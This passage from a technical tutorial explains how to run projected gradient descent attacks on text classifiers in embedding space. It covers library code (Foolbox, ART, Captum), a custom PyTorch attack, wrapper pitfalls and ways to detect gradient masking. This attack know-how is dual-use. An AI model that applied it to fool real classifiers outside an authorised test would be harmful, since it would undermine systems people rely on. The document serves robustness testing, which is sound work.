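The limits lie 0.01 beyond the largest value in the packed tensor, so a perturbation of at most 0.01 can't exceed them. Foolbox normally sets the step size relative to ε, but `abs_stepsize` overrides this. The last result, `wrong`, marks every text that the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before the attack. The share of unmarked texts is therefore the robust accuracy, not the share of attacks that failed.

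The ART version is longer because of the declared shape and the conversion to NumPy:

```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=packed_wrapper, loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=tuple(packed.shape[1:]), nb_classes=2,
    clip_values=None)
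attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=0.01, eps_step=0.001, max_iter=40)
adv = attack.generate(packed.cpu().numpy(),
                      y=np.eye(2)[labels.cpu().numpy()])
```

The last line supplies the true labels as one-hot rows. Without them, ART would use the model's own predictions as the labels.

All three programs take forty sign steps of 0.001 from the original embeddings within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. They should give nearly the same robust accuracy, so a clear difference suggests a setup mistake, such as a wrong mask or loss.

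### ART's Hugging Face class

ART has included a class for Hugging Face models, `HuggingFaceClassifierPyTorch`, since version 1.16, but ART's notebook for the class covers only image models. The notebook trains several on CIFAR-10 and attacks each on 100 test images with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 1/255.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
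| Vision transformer (ViT) | Ordinary | 98% | 1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarial | 88% | 43% |
| Swin, another vision transformer | Ordinary | 92% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | Ordinary | 89% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | Adversarial | 70% | 47% |

Adversarial training clearly helped, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and training the vision transformer this way took an estimated 15 hours on one GPU. The two adversarially trained models are too close to rank, because with only 100 images the 95% confidence interval around 43% runs from about 33% to 53%.

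The notebook also runs the attack without the true labels, so the attack may have corrected the adversarially trained vision transformer's predictions for some of the 12 images it originally misclassified. The model's accuracy could therefore be somewhat below 43% under an attack that uses the true labels.

The Hugging Face class has an argument called `processor`, a function that converts each batch into the form the model needs. In the notebook, it enlarges CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images to the 224 × 224 that the vision transformer takes. According to the notebook, many attacks need this function to be differentiable. Enlarging an image is differentiable but tokenizing text is not, so a tokenizer can't serve as the `processor`. For text, it is simpler to use the packed wrapper with the ordinary `PyTorchClassifier`, which the Hugging Face class is built on.

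### Has text support been added?

In early 2024, ART contributor f4str proposed a class that takes a language model together with its tokenizer (*Hugging Face Language Models Implementation*). The proposal, which was still open in May 2024, covered running the model but not computing loss gradients, which f4str planned to add later. Without those gradients, the class as proposed could not have supported PGD.

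Later documents for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox show no sign of text support. The release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* list new object-detection models and a robustness score, but nothing for text. As of June 2026, the library's documentation index had groups for speech recognition, object tracking and other tasks, but none for language. The index is incomplete, since it omits the Hugging Face image class, so an undocumented text feature could still exist.

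SecML-Torch's *secmlt.models.hugging_face package* describes a wrapper for Hugging Face language models that takes token IDs and predicts the next token. A PGD attack on a sentiment classifier needs a model that takes embeddings and returns scores for the labels, so this wrapper doesn't help.

### When to use a library and when to write the attack

A library is the better choice when one norm applied to one tensor describes the permitted changes. Its code has had more use than a new program, and other testers can repeat the attack from the version number and settings. The choice for other tests depends on what the budget limits and what form the result must take:

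| What the test needs | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| The same limit on every coordinate | Captum, Foolbox or ART |
| One $\ell_2$ budget for the whole text | Foolbox |
| A different $\ell_\infty$ limit for each token | ART, with an array for ε |
| A separate $\ell_2$ budget for each token | Custom code |
| A result made of real tokens | Custom code or a text attack library |
| A classifier that reads its label from the last real token | Custom wrapper or custom code |

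Foolbox and ART treat everything after the batch dimension as one vector when they compute an $\ell_2$ norm, so they can't limit each token's perturbation separately. Captum could if the user passed each token's embedding as a separate tensor, because it projects each tensor on its own. But its $\ell_2$ attack would still take sign steps, which makes it a weak test.

The attack loop has to project the perturbed embeddings onto those of real tokens, and none of the three PGD implementations has a setting for this. Pooling is also a problem for models such as GPT-2, whose Hugging Face classifier uses token IDs to find the last non-padding token. When it receives only embeddings, it may base its prediction on a padding position.

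## How is a custom PGD attack for a sequence classifier written?

Giving each token its own $\ell_2$ budget takes custom code, because Foolbox and ART can't limit tokens separately and Captum takes sign steps. The attack fits in about forty lines of PyTorch, plus three short helpers that compute the logits, the loss and the length of each token's vector:

```python
import torch

def encoder_logits(model, embeds, batch):
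    rest = {k: v for k, v in batch.items() if k != "input_ids"}
    return model(inputs_embeds=embeds, **rest).logits

def margin_loss(logits, labels):
    index = labels.unsqueeze(1)
    correct = logits.gather(1, index).squeeze(1)
    others = logits.scatter(1, index, float("-inf"))
    return others.max(dim=1).values - correct

def lengths(x):
    return x.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True).clamp_min(1e-12)

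def pgd_attack(model, batch, labels, editable, eps, alpha, steps=40,
               get_logits=encoder_logits, loss_fn=margin_loss):
    model.eval()

    # 1. Look up the embeddings, outside the gradient computation.
    with torch.no_grad():
        embeds = model.get_input_embeddings()(batch["input_ids"])

    # 2. Mark the tokens that may change.
    mask = (editable * batch["attention_mask"]).unsqueeze(-1).to(embeds)

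    # 3. Start each token at a random distance in a random direction.
    delta = torch.randn_like(embeds) * mask
    delta = eps * torch.rand_like(mask) * delta / lengths(delta)

    best_delta = torch.zeros_like(embeds)
    best_loss = embeds.new_full((len(embeds),), float("-inf"))

    for step in range(steps + 1):
        # 4. Run the model and compute one loss per text.
        delta.requires_grad_()
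        loss = loss_fn(get_logits(model, embeds + delta, batch), labels)
        if not torch.isfinite(loss).all():
            raise ValueError("The loss is not finite.")

        # 5. Keep the best point found so far for each text.
        better = loss.detach() > best_loss
        best_loss = torch.where(better, loss.detach(), best_loss)
        best_delta = torch.where(better[:, None, None],
                                 delta.detach(), best_delta)
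        if step == steps:
            break

        # 6. Differentiate with respect to delta only.
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss.sum(), delta)

        # 7. Move each token by alpha, then project it.
        delta = delta.detach() + alpha * mask * grad / lengths(grad)
        delta = delta * (eps / lengths(delta)).clamp(max=1)

    # 8. Run the model again on the best points.
    with torch.no_grad():
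        logits = get_logits(model, embeds + best_delta, batch)
    return best_delta, logits
```

The following code runs the attack on two reviews of different lengths:

```python
from transformers import (AutoModelForSequenceClassification,
                          AutoTokenizer)

name = "path/to/a-sentiment-model"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name).float()
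model.requires_grad_(False)

texts = ["this is such an amazing movie!", "i loved it"]
labels = torch.tensor([1, 1])
batch = tokenizer(texts, padding=True, truncation=True,
                  return_special_tokens_mask=True, return_tensors="pt")
editable = 1 - batch.pop("special_tokens_mask")

delta, logits = pgd_attack(model, batch, labels, editable,
                           eps=0.25, alpha=0.025)
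still_correct = logits.argmax(dim=1) == labels
```

Label 1 means "positive" here, but some models number their labels differently, so the tester should check `model.config.id2label`. For BERT, an ε of 0.25 is roughly a quarter of the distance from a fairly common word to its nearest neighbours. Other models need their own value, found by the calibration described earlier.

### What each part does

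The function looks up the embeddings inside `torch.no_grad()`, which detaches them from the embedding table. The embeddings then stay fixed, and the attack changes only δ.

The mask has shape (texts, tokens, 1), so each value applies to a token's whole vector. Multiplying by the attention mask keeps padding fixed even if `editable` marks it by mistake.

The random start perturbs each token in a random direction by a length drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. Drawing the length separately also produces starts near the original text, whereas a uniform draw from the ball of radius ε would put almost every token at a distance close to ε.

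Each pass through the loop runs the model on `embeds + delta` and computes one margin loss per text. The function then updates the best point for each text separately, because one text may reach its highest loss at step 12 and another at step 40. The loop runs one more time than the number of steps so that it also checks the point reached by the last step.

`torch.autograd.grad` returns the gradient with respect to δ without changing any `.grad` fields. The attack divides each row of that gradient by its length and multiplies it by α, so every permitted token moves by exactly α. The projection then shrinks a row of δ only if it is longer than ε. For example, with ε = 0.25, a row of length 0.275 is multiplied by 0.909, while a row of length 0.2 is unchanged.

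On a linear model, forty steps of size ε/10 achieve more than 99% of the largest possible change in the score, even when the initial perturbation is perpendicular to the gradient.

The last forward pass recomputes the predictions from the stored perturbations to catch recording mistakes, such as storing one text's perturbation as another's. A tester can also check that no row of `best_delta` is longer than ε, apart from rounding, and that the rows of fixed tokens are exactly zero.

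Without the check for a finite loss, a text whose loss is "not a number" (NaN) would silently count as robust. NaN is never greater or less than any number, so the text's record would never update and the function would return δ = 0.

The argument `eps` can also be a tensor with one value per token, such as a fixed fraction of each token's distance to its nearest neighbour. Replacing the body of `lengths` with `x.flatten(1).norm(dim=1)[:, None, None].clamp_min(1e-12)` gives the whole text one budget instead, because the step and the projection then both treat the text as a single vector.

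### Which tokens may change

For a BERT model, the tokenizer pads the shorter review to the length of the longer one:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | (classification) | this | is | such | an | amazing | movie | ! | (separator) |
| May change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second review | (classification) | i | loved | it | (separator) | (padding) | (padding) | (padding) | (padding) |
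| May change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perturbing the padding doesn't change the label in BERT, because the attention mask hides the padding and the gradient there is zero. Padding still matters when the whole text shares a single perturbation budget, because a random start spread over all nine rows of the second review would put about 44% of its squared length into padding.

Some custom classifiers average the final vectors over all positions, including padding. An attack on such a model could change the label by perturbing the padding, which no user can edit. A non-zero gradient at a padding position therefore suggests that the model or its wrapper handles the mask incorrectly.

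The example keeps the classification and separator tokens fixed because a reviewer can't edit them. Every review begins with the same classification token, and BERT predicts the label from the final vector at that position. If the attack could perturb that token, a success might reveal little about the words of the review.

Including both special tokens also loosens the budget, especially for short texts. With $k$ editable tokens, the whole perturbation can have a length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, so two extra tokens raise the limit by 13% for the first review and 29% for the second. To reproduce a paper that perturbs every real token, a tester can pass `batch["attention_mask"]` as `editable`, but the result is not comparable with one that keeps special tokens fixed.

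The tokenizer's special-token mask may not cover every token that a user can't edit. For example, if a developer places each review inside a fixed instruction, the mask misses the instruction's words because they are ordinary tokens, so the tester has to set their entries in `editable` to zero.

### The first test: no perturbation

Before attacking anything, the tester should confirm that the model gives the same logits for unperturbed embeddings as for token numbers:

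```python
def check_zero(model, batch, get_logits=encoder_logits):
    model.eval()
    with torch.no_grad():
        embeds = model.get_input_embeddings()(batch["input_ids"])
        torch.testing.assert_close(
            get_logits(model, embeds, batch), model(**batch).logits,
            atol=1e-4, rtol=1e-4)
```

The tolerances come from Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, a guide for contributors to the Transformers library, which uses them to compare a model's logits with stored values. They allow a difference of 0.0001 plus 0.01% of the logit, so a logit of 3 may differ by up to 0.0004. According to the guide, results also vary slightly between GPU generations, so both runs should use the same hardware.

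The batch must contain texts of different lengths. If all the texts have the same length, there is no padding, and the most common errors can't appear.

| Which logits differ | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Those of the shorter texts only | The classifier reads its label from a padding position, or the tokens have the wrong position numbers |
| All of them, by the same amounts on every run | An input is missing, such as the segment numbers of a text pair, or the embeddings lack a scaling factor |
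| All of them, by different amounts on every run | Dropout is still active |

The third fault can occur even after `eval()`. `torch.nn.functional.dropout` is active by default, so a custom layer that calls it without passing `training=self.training` keeps setting values to zero at random.

A second check is to run each text alone, without padding, and compare its logits with those from its row of the batch. This finds errors that affect token-number and embedding inputs equally, such as the averaging over padding described above. `check_zero` would miss that error because both of the runs it compares contain it.

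### What happens after the embeddings enter the model

The operations that follow `inputs_embeds`, and so the meaning of ε, differ between architectures:

| Model | What it does to `inputs_embeds` |
|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | Adds position and segment vectors, then applies layer normalisation |
| ModernBERT | Applies layer normalisation, and encodes position later, inside attention |
| GPT-2 | Adds position vectors |
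| Gemma 2 | Multiplies by the square root of the embedding width |
| Gemma 3 | Uses the vectors as they are, because the lookup has already scaled them |

ModernBERT, a more recent encoder of the same kind as BERT, also applies layer normalisation and dropout to vectors supplied through `inputs_embeds`. The first version of Hugging Face's *Add inputs_embeds param to ModernBertModel* would have skipped both steps, because it used the supplied vectors in place of the model's whole embedding stage. The final version keeps them. It also raises an error if the caller supplies both token IDs and embeddings, or neither, which is why `encoder_logits` removes `input_ids`.

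RoBERTa numbers positions differently depending on whether it receives token IDs or embeddings. With token IDs, it skips padding and starts counting at the first real token. With embeddings, it counts every position, because embeddings don't show which positions are padding, according to a comment in Hugging Face's code. If there are four padding tokens on the left, the first real token has position 2 with token IDs but 6 with embeddings, so in the second case the model adds the wrong position vectors to every real token. Padding on the right avoids the problem because the real tokens get the same numbers either way. Passing the correct `position_ids` explicitly also avoids it.

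The two Gemma models show why the function calls `get_input_embeddings()` instead of reading rows from the embedding table. In Hugging Face's code, Gemma 2 multiplies the embeddings after it receives them as `inputs_embeds`. The factor is 48 for embeddings of width 2,304, so a perturbation of length 0.1 grows to 4.8. Gemma 3's embedding layer multiplies the vectors before returning them, so a perturbation added afterward isn't scaled. If the two models' embedding tables had the same scale, the same ε would be 48 times as strict for Gemma 3.

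If a tester copied rows directly from Gemma 3's embedding table, the input vectors would be far too short and the zero-perturbation test would fail. The token distances used for calibration must also come from the embedding layer's output, since ε limits changes to that output.

Some newer models use the token numbers more than once. Raschka's *per layer embeddings* describes how the smaller "E" models of Gemma 4 look up a second set of vectors for each token and add them in later layers. According to Hugging Face's *[Gemma4] Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline*, these vectors combine one part that depends on the token's identity and another computed from the ordinary embeddings. Perturbing the ordinary embeddings changes only the second part, so the model receives a changed vector for "amazing" together with unchanged information that the token is "amazing". An attack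 on these models therefore covers only part of the model's input, and `encoder_logits` may need changes to supply the rest.

### Classifiers built on decoders

GPT-2 and most large language models are decoders, in which each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones. Only the last non-padding token's representation can reflect the whole text, so a decoder-based classifier predicts the label from it.

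GPT-2's tokenizer splits the first review into seven tokens and the second into three. Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* notes that Transformers tokenizers pad on the right by default. The classifier should therefore read the second review at position 3. It can find that position from token numbers by looking for the last token that isn't padding, but it can't do this with embeddings, so it reads position 7 instead.

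Version 5.17.0 still behaved this way. The classifier "cannot guess the padding tokens when `inputs_embeds` are passed", according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, so it takes the last value in each row. The shared classification head that Hugging Face (2025) provides for decoders does the same and logs a warning. The library logs this warning only once, and also does so when the last position happens to be correct, so the warning's presence or absence is weak evidence of whether the classifier used the correct position.

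The mistake is hard to notice because the result looks plausible. The padding position can still use information from the three real tokens before it, so its logits change with the review and their gradients look useful. But the model never learned to classify from that position, and the attack would measure how easily an output that users don't see can be changed.

The remedy is to find the right position from the token numbers before discarding them, and to apply the final layer there:

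```python
def decoder_logits(model, embeds, batch):
    ids = batch["input_ids"]
    position = torch.arange(ids.shape[1], device=ids.device)
    last = (position * (ids != model.config.pad_token_id)).argmax(dim=1)
    hidden = model.base_model(
        inputs_embeds=embeds, attention_mask=batch["attention_mask"],
        use_cache=False).last_hidden_state
    row = torch.arange(len(ids), device=ids.device)
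    return model.score(hidden[row, last])
```

The only other change is to pass `get_logits=decoder_logits` to `pgd_attack` and `check_zero`. Setting `use_cache=False` stops the model from storing intermediate results that are useful only for generating text.

This function finds the last token by applying the same rule to token IDs as the library's own head, so the attack targets the classifier as users run it. Using the attention mask instead would usually give the same answer, but not always. GPT-2 has no padding token of its own, so many developers reuse the end-of-text token as padding. If a text really ends with that token, the attention mask counts it as part of the text, but the library's head skips it.

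The model's configuration must also specify the padding token. Otherwise, the shared head raises an error for batches of more than one sequence, and `decoder_logits` fails for any batch size.

Padding on the left seems simpler because the last position always holds a real token. However, GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each absolute position, so left padding shifts the text to positions it would not otherwise occupy. Hugging Face's documentation recommends padding on the right for this reason. Models with rotary position encoding are not affected because they depend on the distances between tokens.

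The second drawback concerns older versions of the library. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) changed how classifiers across the library find the last real token. BioGPT, a decoder for biomedical text, kept an older rule until *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* (Sun) replaced it. The older rule counted the real tokens and used that count as the position to read. For the second review padded on the left, it would read position 3 of 7, which is padding. Sun describes the resulting logits and loss as "silently wrong".

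In that case the embeddings give the right logits and the token numbers give the wrong ones. `check_zero` would report a difference but not which logits were wrong. Running the text alone would identify them.

### Evaluation mode and dropout

If dropout (by default 10% in GPT-2) stays on during an attack, every forward pass runs a slightly different model.

Dropout noise weakens the gradients, but it inflates the number of successes because the attack keeps the best of many noisy losses. If dropout alone makes a model mislabel a review in 2% of passes, the chance of at least one wrong label in 40 independent passes is 55%, even if the perturbation does nothing. Running the last step of `pgd_attack` without dropout would expose such a false success.

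TextAttack's wrapper for Hugging Face models, which supplies gradients to attacks such as HotFlip, switches the model to training mode before computing them. It runs the model once to get a predicted label and again to compute the loss for that label. Dropout differs between the two runs, so near the decision boundary the second run may predict a different label. The wrapper then returns the model to evaluation mode, which the library uses to check whether an attack has succeeded. The dropout noise can therefore weaken the library's gradient attacks, but it does not create false successes.

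Calling `eval()` can increase memory use because it disables gradient checkpointing in Hugging Face's code. Many developers train large models with checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. A batch that fits in memory during training may therefore not fit during an attack, and the simplest remedy is a smaller batch.

The function leaves the model in evaluation mode. Code that trains the model afterwards must call `model.train()` again.

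### Frozen weights

The example freezes the weights with `requires_grad_(False)` to save memory, because PyTorch stores extra intermediate results for weights that might need gradients. Freezing doesn't change the attack's result, since `torch.autograd.grad`, which Torchattacks also uses, computes only the requested gradient.

Calling `loss.backward()` instead would be riskier with unfrozen weights, because it adds the attack's gradients to those stored with each weight. If a training loop then took a step without clearing them, that step would also push the weights towards a lower attack loss. The example freezes the weights outside `pgd_attack` because a function that froze them on every call would stop a later training run from changing them.

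### Summed and averaged losses

The function needs a separate loss for each text to keep that text's best point, but PyTorch needs a single number to differentiate, so the function adds the losses together. Each text still gets the same gradient as it would if it were processed alone, because its loss doesn't depend on the perturbations of the other texts.

Averaging the loss over a batch would divide each text's gradient by the number of texts. Normalising the steps cancels this division, but raw gradient steps in a batch of 32 would be 1/32 as long as those for a single text, so the measured robustness would depend on the batch size.

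Hugging Face's classifiers compute a loss when given labels, but they return a single loss value for the whole batch, so `pgd_attack` uses the logits instead.

### Zero gradients

Dividing a zero gradient by its length would give "not a number". The minimum of $10^{-12}$ in `lengths` prevents this, so a token with a zero gradient doesn't move. A gradient shorter than $10^{-12}$ gives a step shorter than α, but this rarely matters with the margin loss because the loss's gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

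A tester should count the editable tokens with zero gradient at the first step. Normally there are almost none. If every token of a text has a zero gradient, the attack stays at its random start, and the text will probably count as robust even if it isn't. The positions of the zeros can also help locate a fault. In a decoder, tokens after the position the classifier reads can't affect the label, so zeros in the second half of a text suggest that the classifier reads the wrong position.

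### Half precision

Many models now come in 16-bit formats. The example converts the weights to single precision with `.float()`, which is easy for a model the size of BERT. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter decoder take up 28 GB in single precision, so the tester may have to keep them in 16 bits.

Small gradients can round to zero in float16, whose smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. For example, averaging the loss over 64 texts shrinks a gradient of $10^{-6}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, which rounds to zero. Summing the losses instead avoids this case. Multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before differentiating also protects smaller gradients, provided none of the larger ones overflow. The normalised step then cancels the constant.

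Rounding also affects the perturbed embeddings. If the tester stores δ in single precision and the model converts `embeds + delta` to 16 bits, the model receives a slightly different point from the one recorded, and the rounded point may lie just outside the budget. The tester should measure the perturbation after the conversion.

The zero-perturbation test also loses precision in bfloat16. Near 3, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.016 apart, so a tolerance of 0.0001 is meaningless there, and a looser one can hide small errors. Rounding can even change constants. According to a comment in Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code, the scaling factor for a width of 3,072 becomes 55.5 instead of 55.4256. The test is best run once in single precision, on a smaller model of the same architecture if necessary.

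### Cost

For $T$ steps, the function makes $T + 2$ forward passes and $T$ backward passes per text. A backward pass through a transformer normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and half of that goes to computing the gradients of the weights. The attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Forty steps therefore take about as much compute as 82 forward passes, and five restarts of 40 steps each take about as much as 410.

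Roitman gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised models. At that speed, attacking 1,000 texts one at a time, with one start each, would take between 14 and 96 minutes. Batching the texts on a GPU reduces this considerably.

Padding can cancel much of the time saved by batching. TextAttack's gradient function pads every text to the model's maximum length. With a limit of 512, a nine-token review takes up about 57 times as many positions as it needs. Sorting the test set by length before dividing it into batches keeps padding low.

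If only the label matters, the attack can drop each text as soon as the model mislabels it. Suppose the model mislabels 600 of 1,000 texts by step 5 and still labels the rest correctly after all 40 steps. The attack then takes at most 19,000 steps across all texts instead of 40,000. When it drops a text, the code must remove the same row from the embeddings, masks, labels and records.

### Targeted attacks

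A targeted attack needs a loss that rises as the model approaches the attacker's chosen label:

```python
def targeted_loss(logits, targets):
    return -margin_loss(logits, targets)
```

For a targeted attack, the tester passes the target labels instead of the true ones, and the attack succeeds when the prediction equals the target. Torchattacks reverses the sign of the loss and still steps uphill, while Captum leaves the loss unchanged and steps downhill. Either works, but doing both cancels the change and drives the model away from the target. Reversing the loss suits `pgd_attack` better, because the function also records the point with the highest value as the best.

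### Regression

A regression model outputs one number, such as a rating from 1 to 5. Hugging Face treats a classifier with a single output as a regression model and trains it on the squared error. That loss is a poor choice for an attack because its gradient is zero when the prediction is exactly right, and otherwise increasing the loss pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error.

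Suppose the true rating is 3.0 and the model predicts 3.1. Within the budget, an attack could raise the prediction to 3.4 or lower it to 2.0. Squared error leads upwards, to an error of 0.4, and misses the error of 1.0 in the other direction. It is safer to run the attack twice and keep the larger error for each text:

```python
def raise_output(logits, labels):
    return logits.squeeze(-1)

def lower_output(logits, labels):
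    return -logits.squeeze(-1)
```

The tester must also decide in advance how large an error counts as a failure, since there is no label to flip. The calls to `squeeze` matter if the tester later subtracts the true ratings from the outputs. Without them, PyTorch would subtract ratings of shape (32) from outputs of shape (32, 1) and return a 32 × 32 table of every output minus every rating, without raising an exception.

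Some sentiment models have a single output, whose sign gives the predicted label. For these models, the loss should be `(1 - 2 * labels) * logits.squeeze(-1)`, with labels of 0 and 1. This loss is positive when the prediction is wrong.

### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. A support message might be about a refund, a delivery and a complaint at the same time. The example in Hugging Face's documentation assigns a label when its probability is above 0.5, which is the same as a logit above zero. The matching loss for an attack that wants any error is:

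```python
def any_label_wrong(logits, labels):
    return ((1 - 2 * labels) * logits).max(dim=1).values
```

Here `labels` has a row of zeros and ones for each text. If the first two labels are correct and the logits are 2.0, 0.3 and −4.0, the three values are −2.0, −0.3 and −4.0. The maximum is −0.3, so the attack concentrates on the second label, delivery, which is closest to changing. The usual training loss averages over all labels, so it would spread the attack across them.

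An attack on one label uses only that column. Replacing `max` with `min` gives an attack that succeeds only when every decision is wrong. These are different threat models, and their success rates can differ greatly on the same classifier. The comparison of predictions with labels also has to change, because `argmax` selects a single label and so doesn't suit multi-label output.

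## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

In GitHub issue 2590 for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a user reportedly found that the library's attack succeeded about 50% of the time on a nearly linear problem, while a plain implementation of the same attack succeeded 100% of the time. If both figures are right, the model was not robust to this attack, and ART's failures came from its implementation.

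One likely cause is that ART uses the model's predicted labels when the user supplies none. If ART picks each label by finding the largest output, a two-label model with a single output column gets the same label for every input, because there is only one output to pick.

For the two-input classifier used earlier, with score $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3$, an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 can change the score by up to 0.6. If the attack treats every input as positive, it lowers every score. A positive input's score would fall from 0.5 to −0.1, so the input would be misclassified. A negative input's score would fall from −0.5 to −1.1, so the input would still be classified correctly. On a balanced set of such inputs, the attack would succeed half the time, although an attack with the right labels would always succeed.

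This explanation is an unconfirmed inference from the reported figures. Counting successes separately for each true label would test it, since the fault should produce a success rate near 100% for one label and near 0% for the other.

### What PGD measures

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly at every point of the permitted region. PGD visits only a few dozen of those points, so although finding an error proves that the model is not robust on that input, an error may still exist elsewhere in the region when PGD finds none. The accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where one working attack is enough to disprove a defence but a defender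 has to show that no attack can work.

Testers report the result as robust accuracy or attack success rate, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly before an attack and 45 after it. Its robust accuracy is 45%, or 45 of all 100 inputs. The attack success rate is 50%, because the attack turned 45 of the 90 correct answers into errors. Counting every error after the attack as a success would give 55%, which includes the ten inputs that the model already got wrong.

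The two measures can rank models differently:

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 45% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 36 | 36% | 40% |

Model B has a lower attack success rate but also lower accuracy under attack. Readers can calculate one measure from the other if a paper also reports accuracy before the attack.

A tester who runs several attacks gets the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy by combining the results input by input, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If PGD and another attack each leave 45 of 100 inputs correctly classified, but only 30 are still classified correctly under both, robust accuracy is at most 30%.

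### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients don't lead to errors, even if errors exist. This problem, called gradient masking, can come from the model's design, its training or a step added before the model. Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients when a defence's design causes the masking, and they distinguish three forms. The text examples in this table are illustrations.

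| Form | Cause | Example for text | How an attack can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation with no useful derivative, or numerical errors | A layer that rounds the embeddings | Replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness at test time | Hiding random words before classification | Average the gradient over many random draws |
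| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Very deep computation, often from a repeated procedure | A loop that cleans the embeddings before classification | Search over a different set of variables |

Athalye and colleagues' method for shattered gradients, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real model on the forward pass but replaces the non-differentiable step with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. For example, a defence might round a single input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score $x - 0.45$. At $x = 0.52$ the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.05, so the label is positive. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD never moves. BPDA treats rounding as the identity function, which has a derivative of 1. Four steps of 0.02 then bring $x$ to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, so the score becomes −0.05 and the label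 changes to negative.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were said, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks fully defeated six of these, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences added. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues showed no sign of gradient masking and kept 47% accuracy.

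Text models can have the same problem. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) merges a text model with a second network built to have misleading gradients. The merged model makes similar predictions to the original, but its gradients point to the first token or to common words such as "the", and HotFlip is much less effective against it.

Randomness can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a classifier that hides random words in its input. The classifier resisted attacks best when it used a single random version of each text, and was more vulnerable when it averaged its predictions over several versions. The paper concludes that most of the classifier's apparent robustness came from the randomness disrupting the attack.

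The problem did not end with the defences of 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested an image defence whose creators had offered its gradients, which look meaningful to people, as partial evidence of robustness. The paper found that the model had very little robustness.

### Overconfident text classifiers

A model can hide its weakness simply by being too confident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the logits of a DeBERTa classifier (a transformer similar to BERT) by a large constant. This can't change any label, so the model's accuracy on unaltered film reviews stayed at 89.0%. Its accuracy under four text attacks rose, in three cases to about three times its original level:

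| Attack | Original model | Logits scaled up | Logits rescaled for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug, which misspells words | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

These attacks choose edits by how much each one lowers the probability of the correct label. When that probability is always close to 1, it provides little basis for choosing useful edits over useless ones.

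Rescaling the model's logits can remove the illusion of robustness, as the last column shows. The tester divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a labelled validation set. The attack then searches for adversarial texts on the rescaled model, and the tester runs the original model on those texts. This worked less well on a model made extremely underconfident, whose accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2% without rescaling and 31.5% with it. Choosing the temperature that made the attack strongest lowered accuracy to 22.0%.

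Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, except that they normalised the gradients. The model gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.96%. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 47.2%, but this fell to 18.8% after rescaling.

PGD with a margin loss and normalised steps largely avoids this fault. But overconfidence can weaken both a PGD attack that uses cross-entropy and the attacks used to check it, such as TextFooler, even though those need no gradients. When it weakens both, agreement between them is poor evidence of robustness.

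### Checking the strength of an attack

Once the zero-perturbation test has shown that the wrapper works, a few more runs can show whether the search works. The following checks adapt the advice of Athalye and Carlini to embedding-space attacks:

| Check | Result to expect | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Record the loss at every step | It rises and then levels off | Wrong sign or labels, steps too large, or masked gradients |
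| Raise ε, with the step size in proportion | Accuracy keeps falling and reaches zero | Wrong input limits or position mask, or masked gradients |
| Try random noise of the same size | It causes fewer errors than PGD | Masked gradients |
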